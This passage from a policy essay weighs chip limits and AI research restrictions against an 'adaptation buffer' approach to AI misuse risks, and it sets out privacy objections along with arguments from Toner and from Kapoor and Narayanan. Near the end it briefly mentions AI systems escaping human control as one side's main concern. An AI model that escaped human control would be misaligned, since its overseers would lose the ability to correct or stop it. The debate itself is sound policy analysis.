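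Their main reason for going this far is that a mistake may be permanent. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that developers make many copies of a model during training, and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Once a dangerous model existed, states would have to control every cluster that could run it, so preventing its training would be far easier. States might also get no warning, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

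The draft combines its chip limits with restrictions on AI research. Without the research restrictions, at the 3-fold rate, the chip limit would have to fall by two-thirds each year until it covered ordinary computers. Even Scher and colleagues reject that outcome, because they doubt that states could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. But a ban on research also has drawbacks, since it would apply to thousands or tens of thousands of people, and inspectors would interview them about their work.

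Privacy is already a problem when governments check company data centres. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, ask who would do the checking, what they would collect, and how they would keep it secure. They expect companies to resist, as Apple did in 2016 when the FBI wanted access to a suspected terrorist's iPhone. They suggest collecting only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and never the data the developer used.

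A check on ordinary computers would be much harder to limit in this way. A computer that could run a dangerous model also holds its owner's letters and medical records, and officials would have to examine millions of innocent people's machines to find a few offenders. North Korea's phones show how intrusive such a system can become. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI is "just distributed computing" and that states could govern it only with an unrealistic degree of control over computers in general.

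### Using the delay to prepare

Toner agrees that AI could help people carry out terrible attacks, but thinks permanent restriction is the wrong goal. She distinguishes between the frontier, meaning the best models at a given time, and a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. Chip controls can work for the frontier because its costs keep rising. The cost of a fixed capability keeps falling, so controls on it must become more invasive even as they become less effective. She compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until the traces in a large plot of land are enough to make its owner a suspect.

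Toner therefore wants governments to treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". They could use it to improve power grid security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop broad-spectrum vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. Limited restrictions would still be useful because they lengthen the buffer. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

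Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, emphasise defence even more in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider restrictions brittle because everything depends on one chokepoint. A discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the controls all at once and leave a society that had relied on them with no other protection. They think restrictions can delay wide access by a few months at most, and that enforcing them for longer would require governments to decide which models and research people may publish.

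Kapoor and Narayanan's best historical evidence comes from computer security. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have long outperformed people, and anyone could download them. Attackers used them, but software companies also used them to find and fix flaws in their own products. They admit that such transitions were painful, and that at one point 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. For biological weapons, where a defender can't simply install a patch, Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the materials, equipment and practical skills that an attacker needs besides information.

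Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may act before defences are ready. Neither side can settle the disagreement by pointing to past technologies, because it concerns capabilities that nobody has yet seen in use.

The two sides disagree partly because they worry about different dangers. Toner's argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she says it doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control, which are MIRI's main concern. She also thinks chip controls can help limit how many developers reach the frontier. A government that fears terrorists and one that fears superintelligence could therefore both want limits on the largest clusters, but they would disagree about whether to restrict a researcher with 20 chips.

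Defenders may not have enough time, either. If they can start only when a leading model appears, they have between four and eight months before open-weight models catch up. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a hospital can't replace its old equipment, and new defences reach devices already in use as slowly as new restrictions do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has so far done little to prepare, partly because so many separate bodies would have to act. Toner proposes starting earlier, as soon as tests show that a capability is coming. She thought that point had already passed for models that can help novices make known pathogens.
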